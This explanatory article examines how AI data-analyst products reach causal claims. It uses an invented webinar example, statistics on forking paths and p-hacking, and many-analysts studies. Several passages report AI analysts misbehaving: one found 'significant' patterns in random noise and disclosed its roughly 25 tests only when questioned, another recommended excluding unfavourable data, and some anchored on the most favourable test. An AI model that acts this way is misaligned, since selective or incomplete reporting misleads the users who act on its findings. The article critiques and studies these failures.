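# Checking causal claims made by conversational AI data analysts

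## How an AI analyst turns a question into a causal claim

An AI analyst is a language-model system that takes data and a question in plain language, writes and runs the analysis code, and reports a conclusion. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all do this with a spreadsheet, and Google, Databricks and Snowflake sell versions that connect directly to a company's existing records. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) describes the work as translating what someone wants to know, step by step and through dialogue, into operations a computer can run and results a person can read. In Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, for example, a user uploads a file, describes the task in a message and gets back a report, a chart or a finished document.

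Users often want to know why something happened. The sample questions in Databricks' *Agent mode in Genie spaces* include "What factors contributed to customer churn last quarter?" (churn is the loss of customers), and Snowflake recommends its Deep Research mode to users who need to understand why something changed. The answer to such a question is a causal claim, a statement that changing one thing would change another, not just that the two vary together. A manager who pays for more webinars because "webinars reduce churn" is assuming that adding webinars will cause fewer customers to leave.

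The makers aim these products at people without statistical training. Microsoft tells users of its Analyst agent "You don't have to be a data analyst", and OpenAI's *Extracting insights with ChatGPT data analysis* says the same about data scientists. Google suggests that users of Gemini in Google Sheets ask how to show "regression and prediction" of their data. People without this training do seem to use the products. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) lists data analysis and coding among the technical tasks that business users say they can now complete, and 75% of users told OpenAI that they could do things they previously could not. These are a vendor's figures about its own customers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI*, 19% of monthly active users of the enterprise version had never tried the data analysis features, so about four in five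 had. Some of those are trained analysts, and others are non-expert users, meaning people who act on the conclusion but could not have done or fully reviewed the analysis.

Training is of limited help when software writes the analysis code. Drawing on earlier studies, *I Need to Find That One Chart* (Gu, Palani and Setlur, 2026) reports that people who no longer write the code are less engaged in analytical decisions and less likely to keep a clear picture of their own analysis. An analysis involves many such decisions. An analytic choice, or fork, is any decision in an analysis that could defensibly have gone another way, and a specification is one complete set of choices, which yields one estimate.

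### From the question to a clean table

In an invented example, a software company held a webinar for its customers, and a manager uploads the customer list and asks, "Did the webinar reduce cancellations?" Of the 1,000 customers who attended, 140 cancelled (14%). Of the 1,000 who did not, 240 cancelled (24%). To reach a claim such as "the webinar cut cancellations by 10 percentage points", an AI analyst has to interpret the question, choose what quantity to estimate, clean the data, define the variables, choose a comparison and controls, compute an estimate, apply a rule for reaching a verdict, and write up the result. Real systems move back and forth between these stages, but each stage can be done in more than one way.

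An AI assistant can misinterpret a question even when its code has no errors. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical analyst who asks an assistant how many items bought in November were returned. The assistant answers 5, the number of units. The analyst wanted the number of distinct products, which was 2, but he skims the explanation and accepts the 5. Some current products try to catch such misreadings. In an example from Databricks' *Use a Genie space to explore business data*, a user asks how many customers churned, and the software may respond by asking what counts as churn. Google Cloud says its Looker product may rephrase a question and then display the new wording under the original.

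The manager's question has a deeper ambiguity, because it could be about an association or an effect. An association is a pattern in which two things vary together, and the list shows one, since attenders cancelled less often. The effect of the webinar is the difference between what the attenders did and what the same customers would have done without it. Nobody ever observes what they would have done, so every estimate of an effect uses a stand-in, usually other customers.

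An analyst who has settled on the effect must still choose an estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. It could be the change in the cancellation rate if every customer attended, or the change among those who actually came, which is the better guide to whether the past webinar was worth its cost. The two can differ a great deal if the customers who came were the ones with most to learn. Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, argues that an estimator (a recipe for computing a number from data) means something only in relation to a target and a defensible account of how the data and the treatment arose. The manager's one-line request contains neither. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users to start from the decision they face, to define the key columns, and to ask for "an approach, not just an answer". A user who does so supplies part of the estimand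 that the software would otherwise fill in.

Data cleaning can change the result of an analysis. ChatGPT offers to find and repair missing values, outliers, duplicate rows and wrong data types, sometimes giving the user several options. A blank in the cancellation column may mean that the customer stayed, or that nobody recorded what happened. The cancellation rate will depend on whether the analyst counts blanks as customers who stayed or drops those rows.

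The same is true of definitions. "Attended" could mean registered, logged in, or stayed to the end. "Cancelled" could mean within thirty days or at any time since, and might or might not include customers who moved to the free plan. If attendance and cancellations are in separate files, ChatGPT merges them automatically when the question requires it, so the software also determines which records belong to the same customer.

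### Two readings of one table

The analyst next chooses which groups to compare and which variables to hold fixed, called controls, so that the groups are otherwise similar. For example, if the customer list has a column for account size, the analyst could compare customers whose accounts are about the same size.

| | Attended | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Large accounts | 80 of 800 cancelled (10%) | 30 of 300 cancelled (10%) |
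| Small accounts | 60 of 200 cancelled (30%) | 210 of 700 cancelled (30%) |
| All accounts | 140 of 1,000 cancelled (14%) | 240 of 1,000 cancelled (24%) |

Attenders and non-attenders cancelled at the same rate within each account size. The bottom row shows a 10-point gap only because 80% of attenders were large accounts, compared with 30% of non-attenders, and large accounts cancelled 20 points less often. Multiplying the 50-point difference in the share of large accounts by the 20-point difference in cancellation rates gives 10 points.

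An analyst can remove the difference in account mix by applying each group's rates to one common population. The full list has 1,100 large accounts and 900 small ones, which gives 0.55 × 10% + 0.45 × 30% = 19% for both attenders and non-attenders. With account size held fixed, the estimated effect of the webinar is zero.

Whether zero is the right answer depends on how account size is related to attending the webinar and to leaving. Large customers may have more staff to send to webinars and may also be less likely to leave, whether or not they attend. Size is then a confounder, which means it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so can create an association without an effect. On this reading, the webinar did nothing, and adjusting for size correctly gives an estimate of zero.

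Suppose instead that all 2,000 accounts started out alike, and that the webinar taught customers to roll the software out to more of their teams. With the webinar, 80% of accounts grew large, compared with 30% without it. Size is then a mediator, something through which the cause produces its effect. Adjusting for a mediator hides the part of the effect that passes through it, which in this table is the whole effect. The webinar made an extra 50 of every 100 accounts grow large, and large accounts cancel 20 percentage points less often. It therefore prevented 10 cancellations per 100 customers, but a manager who trusted the adjusted figure would scrap it.

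Nobody can tell from the table alone which reading is right, because the arithmetic is the same in both and only the order of events differs. A column giving each account's size on the day before the webinar would help a lot, because the webinar cannot have changed it. Sizes exported last week would not help, because the webinar may already have affected them. Both readings may also be partly true, with large accounts more likely to attend and attendance then making accounts grow. An unrecorded confounder could also be at work, and there are tests for how strong it would have to be to explain the pattern.

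More automation does not by itself solve this problem. *CausalAgent* (Zhu, 2026) presents a research system built for causal questions. The user uploads a dataset and asks a question in plain language, and the software cleans the data, performs causal structure learning (working out from the data which variables influence which), corrects for bias and writes the report. Structure learning that relies on patterns of independence cannot distinguish between the two webinar stories, because both imply that attendance and cancellation are unrelated within each size group. Someone has to use knowledge from outside the table to choose between them.

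An AI analyst therefore makes a causal assumption whether it leaves account size out or controls for it by habit. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) lists overlooked confounders, poor data cleaning and ill-chosen models among the faults that still leave a report looking polished and defensible. Adjusting for a mediator is arguably harder to spot, because a report with more controls looks more careful.

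### The estimate, the verdict and the story

Once the comparison is settled, the software chooses a statistical method and computes an estimate, along with a measure of how far chance could have moved it. ChatGPT selects among techniques such as t-tests and regression, and OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* warns that its first choice may not match the user's intent.

The standard error describes how much an estimate typically varies by chance from one sample to another. For the raw 10-point gap it is about 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. It extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about 6.6 to 13.4 points. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if attendance and cancellation were unrelated, not the probability that the webinar did nothing.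 For the raw gap it is about one in a hundred million.

These measures address only chance. If account size is a confounder, the gap came from the mix of accounts, and the p-value can be tiny even if the webinar had no effect. The size-adjusted estimate of the effect is zero, but its interval runs from about −4 to +4 points, so the data are still consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

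A verdict rule turns estimates into a conclusion such as "supported". A common rule is to conclude that there is an effect when the p-value falls below 0.05. A stricter rule might also require the effect to be large enough to pay for the webinar. For the adjusted result, a careful rule would give "no clear evidence of an effect" rather than the much stronger "the webinar does not work". In practice the rule may be loose or missing. Rewolinski and colleagues, whose main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, observed agents reading too much into estimates that lacked statistical significance and anchoring on whichever test was most favourable. Anchoring in this way produces false findings when an analyst runs several tests. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* describes an Agent mode that keeps refining its reasoning until it is "confident in the answer", but does not define "confident".

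The last stage is the causal narrative, which joins estimates into a written account of what caused what. Sun's *Introducing Genie Agent Mode* gives an example in which a user asks what is contributing to a spike in reopened customer support cases. The software confirms the spike, runs eight queries that break the cases down in different ways, and reports a rise in bug-related cases and the performance of one regional team as the "primary contributors". It then recommends a review of the procedures for closing cases. Bugs were the largest category in December 2025, with 27 of the month's 76 reopened cases. That makes them a contributor in the sense of a share of the total, but the recommendation depends on "contributor" meaning a cause. None of the steps Sun describes tests whether different closing procedures would reduce the number of reopened cases.

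### What the user sees

Users who view the code can see most of the choices the AI analyst made. The makers' help pages describe the following defaults.

| Product | In the answer itself | Behind a click, a request or a setting |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Answer, tables, charts | An account of the method, on request; generated code for review |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Answer or file, with a plain summary of what Claude did | A reviewable record of its actions |
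| Gemini in Sheets (Google) | Answer, charts | "Analysis steps"; "Show code" |
| Looker (Google Cloud) | Answer, with a chart or table where relevant | "Show reasoning"; "How was this calculated?"; Python code only if an administrator has enabled it |
| Genie, standard chat (Databricks) | Summary, source tables, results, filters applied | Thinking steps; the database query |
| Genie, Agent mode (Databricks) | Report with citations, charts and supporting tables | The queries behind the citations |
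| CoWork, Deep Research (Snowflake) | Structured report with claims traced to data and queries | The sources themselves |

Microsoft's Analyst is harder to classify. At its launch, Microsoft (2025) said that users could watch the Python code run and check Analyst's work, but the current support page describes an easy-to-read report with charts and tables and doesn't mention code or assumptions. In ChatGPT, according to Coursera, users can see the code by clicking a "View analysis" button at the end of the response.

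How an AI analyst handles a "why" question depends on the mode as well as the product. Databricks' guide to standard Genie chat, which still uses the product's former name, Genie spaces, lists "Why were sales low this quarter?" among the questions Genie cannot answer. Databricks' page under the new name recommends Agent mode for investigating why a metric changed. Google Cloud's Looker page recommends the default "Thinking" mode for "why" questions; the alternative, "Fast", displays no reasoning. The same page lists correlation among the analyses Looker does not yet support, and more advanced questions are possible only if an administrator has switched on the code feature. Without that feature, an answer to "why" is likely to rest on totals and breakdowns of totals.

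The manager could follow citations like those Snowflake and Databricks provide to confirm that 14% and 24% are the correct percentages, but no link to a query can show whether the causal explanation for the gap is correct. OpenAI tells users to review the generated code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result. That is sound advice for people who can read code, but it is hard to follow for the non-experts OpenAI also invites to use the tool.

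In 2023 Gu, Shang and colleagues recommended that tools list the assumptions and interpretations behind an analysis. None of the makers' pages describes such a list, with the alternatives the software passed over, as a standard part of the answer. Genie's display of applied filters and Looker's account of the fields and calculations come closest, but they cover only what the software did. If the AI analyst never considered account size, the manager could open every panel and find no mention of it.

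## How unreported choices produce false findings

A p-value threshold of 0.05 is supposed to limit false positives, which are significant results where no effect exists. If the webinar had no effect and the AI analyst ran a single analysis chosen in advance, the p-value would fall below 0.05 about one time in twenty. That rate holds only if the choice of analysis did not depend on the data, and readers of the finished report usually cannot tell whether it did.

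### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

Specification search means trying several specifications and reporting a selected one. When the aim is a significant result, researchers call it p-hacking. Suppose an analyst wants to show that the webinar worked, but gets p = 0.30. The analyst drops customers on the free plan and gets p = 0.12, then redefines attendance as staying to the end, gets p = 0.04 and stops. The search is deliberate, but the analyst may not think of it as cheating. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, blame uncertainty about which choice is right, combined with the wish for a significant result. In about 30 psychology articles, they found that researchers used different cut-offs for discarding reaction times as "too slow", including 1, 2 and 5 seconds. None of these is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them afterwards.

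Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them (Kerr, 1998). *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) distinguishes this from p-hacking, which makes the data fit the hypothesis, whereas HARKing changes the hypothesis to fit the data. The two can be hard to tell apart. If the webinar seems to work only for new customers, a report could present that as support for the original claim (p-hacking) or say that the prediction was about new customers all along (HARKing).

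Open-ended questions to an AI analyst make HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) easy. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, eleven columns of random noise about 100 simulated people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. Claude reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). It called the analysis exploratory but the trend statistically significant. Claude said that it had run about 25 tests only after Kucharski questioned the result, and correcting for them raised the p-value to 0.475. In a fresh session on the same data, Claude reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001) and suggested reasons. Multiplying that p-value by 25 gives only 0.0025, so correcting for 25 tests would not have removed this false finding. Two sessions are too few to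 estimate how often this happens.

Forking paths are the many specifications an analyst might have used had the data looked different, even if the analyst ran only one. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes the problem using y for the data, φ for the analytic choices and T for the resulting test. An analyst who fixes the choices beforehand computes T(y; φ). A p-hacker computes many tests and reports the best. The paper is about an analyst who computes only one test, T(y; φ(y)), but whose choices depend on the data.

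When the choice of analysis depends on the data, the p-value is invalid even if the analyst is completely honest. A p-value is a probability across all the datasets that chance could have produced, so calculating it requires knowing what the analyst would have done with each one.

For example, suppose the webinar had no effect, and the analyst looks at cancellation rates among new and long-standing customers, two groups of equal size with similar overall rates. The analyst sees a gap among the new customers, reasons that they have the most to learn, tests only that group and reports p = 0.04. If the gap had appeared among long-standing customers, the analyst would have tested them instead, on the grounds that they know the software well enough to use the advice. Because the analyst always tests the group with the larger gap, a false positive occurs whenever either group would have produced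 one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost double the 5% expected from a single test. Choosing the group before looking at the cancellations would have kept the probability at 5%.

Gelman and Loken give an example from two 2013 psychology papers. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days and reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. Durante and colleagues, studying fertility and voting, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. In reply to criticism, Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that one hypothesis is compatible with many analyses, and that a different pattern in the data could have made another set of days seem the natural choice. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (Gelman, 2018) gives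 the same answer to researchers who say they made only one comparison, and counts data cleaning among the choices that create forking paths.

Gelman and Loken concede that it is somewhat paradoxical to criticise people for analyses they never ran, but argue that anyone who uses p-values has to accept it. They cannot prove what Beall and Tracy would have done with other data. Their evidence is that similar teams made different choices and that neither had registered a plan.

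Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, rejects part of this reasoning. He argues that an error rate can instead apply to the inference a researcher formally reports. On that view, if someone tests 20 hypotheses and reports one, the error rate for that one is still 5%. The much higher rate for the whole set applies only to a claim about the set. Rubin accepts that hiding the other results can bias broader conclusions in some circumstances. The rate for the whole process is more useful to the manager because they will act on whichever finding it produces.

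Gelman and Loken say that forking paths matter much less when effects and samples are large and measurements are accurate. The p-value of the raw webinar gap is so small that no realistic number of attempts would produce it by luck. Searching is a bigger worry when a result only just passes the threshold.

### How quickly false positives accumulate

When there is no true effect, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of finding no effect. The chance that k independent tests all find no effect is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. The last column below assumes each estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, about the same as that of the size-adjusted webinar estimate.

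| Independent tests, no true effect | Chance of at least one false positive | Average of the largest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 64% | 3.7 points |

A search therefore also exaggerates the size of an effect. If the webinar prevented no cancellations, the best of 20 estimates would still show, on average, a reduction of almost four per 100 customers, close to the roughly 3.9 points a single estimate needs to be significant. The percentages count false positives in both directions. A manager interested only in a reduction would find a significant one about 40% of the time with 20 tests.

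These percentages are upper limits for a given number of tests, because specifications run on the same data overlap. If an analyst drops 50 of 2,000 customers, both analyses include the other 1,950, so a fluke in the first estimate will probably also appear in the second. If two specifications always gave the same answer, running both would add no risk. Stefan and Schönbrodt measured the effect of overlap in simulations. Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes gave a false-positive rate of roughly 40%, as the formula predicts, and correlated outcomes gave lower rates. Trying seven versions of a test for a difference between two groups gave only about 7.5%, compared with 30% for seven independent tests. Testing everyone and then each of two subgroups gave slightly more than 10%. Larger samples did not reduce the risk from switching outcomes or searching subgroups.

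The limits also assume that each test has a true error rate of 5%, which an ignored confounder can push much higher.

Simmons and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers combine several kinds of flexibility. They began with groups of 20 people and no true effect, generated 15,000 samples for each scenario, and counted how often at least one analysis gave p < 0.05.

| Flexibility | False-positive rate |
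|---|---|
| Two correlated outcomes, tested separately and as an average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or letting the effect differ by gender, or neither | 11.7% |
| Running three conditions and comparing any two or all three | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and sample size combined | 14.4% |
| Outcomes, sample size and gender combined | 30.9% |
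| All four combined | 60.7% |

The last figure applies to a researcher who uses every option and reports whichever result is significant, so it does not estimate how many published findings are false. But each option is ordinary, and together they make a false positive more likely than not. With a stricter significance threshold of 0.01, the false-positive rate was still 21.5%.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show what this looks like in a finished report. They reported that 20 students were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, after listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after a control song (p = 0.040). Every sentence of the report was true, and a reader who checked the reported calculation would have found no mistake. But the report left out that they had tested 34 students, dropped a third song, checked the results after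 roughly every ten participants and collected many other measures. They had also controlled for the age of each student's father, and without that control the p-value was 0.33.

AI analysts can inflate false positives in the same way. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (November 2026) tested eleven language models on 240 experiments each, after removing any treatment effect. Each model spent ten rounds looking for a way to adjust the estimate, and saw the p-value after every attempt. False-positive rates ranged from 9.6% to 12.5% across the models, about twice the nominal rate but well below the 40% expected from ten independent tests. When the models had to fix each round's analysis before seeing that round's data, the rates were 5.4–7.9%. Running those same analyses on the complete data and reporting the most significant one raised the rates to 8.8–12.1%.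 This supports Gelman and Loken's argument that what matters is whether analysts make their choices before or after seeing the data. The models could change only the adjustment, whereas someone in a chat can also change which customers, outcome and time period to analyze.

### Follow-up questions in a chat

Suppose the manager's AI analyst adjusts for account size and finds no effect of the webinar. The manager types, "now leave out the small accounts". Large accounts cancelled at 10% whether or not they attended, so there is still no effect. The manager then asks about customers in their first year, next about those who stayed to the end, and finally about cancellations within 90 days. The last analysis shows a 5-point reduction with p = 0.03, and the manager asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The manager chose each follow-up after seeing earlier results, but the AI analyst can describe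 the final analysis accurately, including every filter, without mentioning the four attempts before it.

Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, calls this invisible forking and gives three reasons why AI makes it worse. A new specification takes seconds instead of hours, so people try more of them. The software does not track or flag earlier specifications. And a conversation makes each change feel like a refinement, even though it is also another chance to get a result by luck.

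Ashton illustrates this with a health insurer that wants to know whether a new approval rule reduced unnecessary scans. The case is a composite, not a record of a real analysis.

| Step | Estimated reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Compare before and after | 3% | Not significant |
| Add controls for age and sex | 5% | 0.08 |
| Exclude emergency department scans | 7% | 0.03 |
| Keep only continuously enrolled members | 9% | 0.01 |

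The team reports the 9% and describes the exclusions as improvements in method, which some of them may be. The rule did not apply to emergency scans, so leaving them out is sensible, and a careful analyst might have done so from the start. But the team might well have stopped earlier if the first comparison had given 9%, and that undermines the p-value. In a second invented case, about discounts for annual billing, Ashton has the team measure costs over 6 months instead of 12. This changes the estimand as well as the estimate, so the final number measures something different from the first.

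Multiplying the p-value by the number of analyses run is not a reliable correction, because that number can depend on the results. For the insurer, it gives 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which is still significant. But if the fourth result had not been significant, the team might have run a fifth analysis, and nobody knows how many more. Simmons and colleagues reject this kind of correction for a similar reason: it is unclear which choices, and how many, contributed to a finding.

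Earlier attempts are usually still in the chat, and some products keep a record of what they did, so Ashton's claim that the software has no memory between prompts is too strong for a single conversation. A manager can scroll up and count the attempts, but a colleague who receives only the summary cannot, and a new chat may start without that history. As a remedy, Ashton proposes an "analysis contract", written before the software runs anything.

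The AI analyst may itself suggest analysis choices that can lead to false findings. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff with A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing data from days with unfavourable results. Human analysts' limited time used to restrict searches for favourable results, but each extra analysis now takes very little time. The team running the system has begun to audit completed sessions for exclusions made after seeing results and for searches across metrics or time periods.

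Rewording a question can have the same effect as adding a filter. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025), an opinion paper, warns that researchers may keep changing their prompts until the output supports what they already believed. A user who asks the same thing in five ways may not realise that the software used five different specifications.

A forking path can arise even when the analyst runs only one test. An AI analyst might summarise the customer list, notice a gap among first-year customers, and write code for one test of that group. If the manager asked how many tests it had run, it could truthfully answer "one". The p-value would still be too small if the analyst would have run a different test after seeing a gap somewhere else.

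## What happened when many human teams analysed the same data

A finished report shows one way of analysing the data. To find out what other analyses would show, the organisers of a many-analysts study give the same data and question to independent analysts and compare their answers. Four large studies of this kind, published between 2018 and 2024, covered football refereeing, public opinion, brain imaging and finance. The teams disagreed in all four, sometimes about the direction of an effect.

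### Red cards and skin tone

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams had 61 analysts, 38 of whom had doctorates. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and listed how many red cards each player had received from each referee he had played under. Two raters scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

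The organisers compared the results as odds ratios, which here are the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Because red cards are rare, a ratio of 1.31 means the darkest-skinned players received about 31% more of them per game. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive relationship and nine found no significant relationship.

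The full range of estimates exaggerates how much the teams disagreed. Twenty-six of the 29 estimates fell between 0.89 and 1.48, and the highest was so imprecise that its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The split over statistical significance is harder to dismiss, because someone who hired one of these teams at random would have had a 69% chance of being told there was a relationship and a 31% chance of being told there was no clear evidence of one.

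Two teams arrived at the same odds ratio, 1.21, but reported very different intervals. The first team's interval ran from 1.20 to 1.21. The second team's ran from 0.97 to 1.46, which includes 1, so its result was not significant. The first team treated every pairing of a player and a referee as a separate piece of evidence, while the second allowed for the same people appearing in many rows, which is safer. Someone who read only the first report would have seen a remarkably precise estimate and no sign of a problem.

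The teams also disagreed about controls. All of them accounted for the number of games played, but they used 21 different combinations of other variables. Three teams used no other controls. During the group's discussions, one team leader found that controlling for a player's league and club might explain some of the non-significant results. The dataset recorded league and club at the time of collection, but many of the cards dated from earlier in players' careers. Account sizes exported after the webinar have the same problem. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to keep.

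Variation between teams is a different problem from the false positives that come from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that the estimates would still have varied if every team had registered its plan in advance, because the plans would have differed. A manager who makes an AI analyst commit to a plan therefore guards against those false positives, but the estimate may still depend on which plan the analyst chose.

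### Immigration and support for social policy

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test the long-standing hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The teams received survey answers from 31 countries, collected in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016, and figures for the level of immigration and its rate of change. Each team submitted an analysis plan before running its models. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a significant result to get published.

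Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates. When each team was given equal weight, about a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 16.9% were significantly positive, and the rest, a little over half, were not distinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, so there were 89 written conclusions. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 held that these data could not test it. One team reached that last conclusion after preliminary checks and ran no further tests.

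The organisers then tried to identify which choices had produced the spread. They recorded 166 features of the models and the teams, and predicted the estimates from the 107 that at least three teams shared. Design choices accounted for 2.6% of the variance and the researchers' characteristics for at most 1.2%, while 95.2% remained unexplained.

The teams' choices (and mistakes) must still have produced the differences, because the same code run on the same data gives the same estimate. But the attempt to give each choice a typical effect of its own failed. Leaving out one country, for example, might raise the estimate with one set of controls and lower it with another. Breznau and colleagues also looked at many pairs of choices, but 71 teams are too few to test many combinations at once, and 59 of the recorded features were too rare to include. Even when they simulated 2,304 specifications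 from a known menu of 23 choices, the choices explained only about 16% of the variance. So a user with a complete list of an analyst's choices still can't tell how much each one moved the result until someone changes that choice and runs the analysis again.

### Similar evidence, different verdicts

Teams can disagree about a verdict while agreeing on most of the evidence, as the brain-imaging study shows. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) describes how 70 teams analysed scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. Each of nine hypotheses predicted activity in a particular brain region. The teams answered yes or no to each hypothesis using their own usual methods and criteria, and no two teams followed the same steps.

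For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams said yes, and for each of three others only 5.7% did. The teams agreed less on the other five, with between 21.4% and 37.1% saying yes. On average across all nine, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% for an even split.

Before giving a verdict, each team had produced a map showing how strong the evidence was at every point in the brain. Many of these maps were similar, but even teams with very similar maps sometimes gave opposite answers. The teams had used different cut-offs and drawn the regions differently, yet the answers varied about as much when the organisers applied one cut-off method and one set of regions to every map. This is probably because small differences between maps can change a yes-or-no answer when the evidence is near the cut-off. Pooling all the teams' maps gave significant activity for eight of the nine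 hypotheses. Someone comparing two AI analysts should therefore look at their estimates first, because one may report "supported" and the other "not supported" from nearly the same number.

Some of the disagreement came from errors. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to those of the main group. Four of these teams used models that did not properly separate the brain's response to possible gains from its general activity during the task. Breznau and colleagues also found coding mistakes when they could not reproduce some teams' results. The disagreement measured in many-analysts studies therefore includes errors as well as defensible differences of judgement, though a user who gets one report from one analyst is exposed to both.

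Researchers expected far more significant findings than the teams reported. Before the brain-imaging results were public, researchers traded on what share of teams would report a significant finding for each hypothesis. The average prediction was 60% among those who had analysed the data and 69% among those who had not, but the true average was below a third.

### Nonstandard errors

A standard error covers chance differences between samples, but not differences in how analysts would analyse the same data. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) measures this second kind of uncertainty by having many analysts estimate the same thing from the same data. The nonstandard error is the interquartile range of their estimates, meaning the width of the middle half. It would be zero if every analyst used the same method.

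In one study, 164 teams analysed the same 720 million trade records for a European share-index future, covering 2002 to 2018. They estimated the average yearly change in six features of the market. For market efficiency, roughly how closely prices follow a random walk, the median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year. The nonstandard error, which measures how much estimates varied between teams, was 6.7 percentage points.

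The median standard error for the same question was 2.5 points, which has to be converted before it can be compared with the spread between analysts. The middle half of a normal distribution is 1.35 standard deviations wide, so sampling error of 2.5 points would by itself spread the middle half of estimates over 1.35 × 2.5 = 3.4 points. The actual spread between analysts was about twice that.

The interquartile range is useful here because a few extreme answers barely affect it. One team reported that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year, which pulled the average estimate up to 446.3%.

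A simple equation shows why more data will not cure the problem. Menkveld and colleagues write analyst j's estimate as

X_j = e_j + ε_j

where e_j is the value that the analyst's chosen method would settle on with unlimited data, and ε_j is sampling error. As the sample grows, ε_j shrinks towards zero, but the differences between the e_j stay. In the webinar example, the raw gap in cancellations had a standard error of 1.7 points, and adjusting for account size moved the estimate by 10 points. With two million customers in the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.05 points, and the adjustment would still move the estimate by 10.

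In the finance study, the time scale was one of the choices that affected the results. Teams that compared price movements over short intervals, such as seconds and minutes, tended to find that efficiency had declined. Some teams that used longer intervals, such as days and months, found that it had improved. Both approaches measure the same concept, and the question gave no reason to prefer either.

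Feedback brought the teams' estimates closer together, reducing the nonstandard error by 47.2% over the whole process. They received comments from two reviewers, then saw the five highest-rated papers, and finally could revise their estimates once more. Their closer agreement may reflect both better analysis and imitation, because in the last round teams could report a number without any code to produce it. Agreement among teams that have read the same five papers is weaker evidence than agreement among teams that have not seen each other's work. In the immigration study, teams could also revise after seeing the others' results, but none did.

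### Do skill and prior beliefs explain the differences?

The red-card study gives little support to the idea that weak analysts caused the disagreement and that a good one would resolve it. Among the nine teams with the strongest statistical backgrounds, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others, and the estimates were about equally scattered in both groups. Teams whose methods their peers rated more highly also got similar results to the rest, with a median odds ratio of 1.31 against 1.28.

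In the much larger finance study, better analyses did agree more closely. The nonstandard error was a third smaller when reviewers' ratings were one standard deviation higher, and a quarter smaller when the reproducibility of a team's results from its code was one standard deviation higher. Seniority, publications and experience made almost no difference to the nonstandard error, although they did make extreme estimates less common. The quality of an analysis therefore seems to be a better guide than the analyst's credentials, but non-experts lack the training to judge that quality.

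Two studies tested whether analysts find what they already believe, and neither found clear evidence that they do. Before team leaders saw the data, Silberzahn and colleagues asked them how likely they thought it was that referees favoured light-skinned players. The correlation between their answers and their final estimates was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.49. With only 29 teams, this doesn't rule out a moderate link. Beliefs stated after the analysis correlated more strongly with the estimates, at about 0.4, which suggests that the leaders changed their minds in response to their results. Breznau and colleagues found no significant association between what teams reported and the researchers' attitudes to immigration or belief in the hypothesis.

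A later analysis of the immigration experiment, Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), came to the opposite conclusion. It used the views on immigration policy that 158 of the researchers, in 71 teams, had given before they began. The working-paper version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that pro-immigration teams estimated more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, and anti-immigration teams more negative ones. Teams with strong views in either direction used methods that their peers rated lower, and these lower-rated models helped to produce the difference. On this account, ideology affects results through ordinary design decisions, each of which might look unremarkable in a report.

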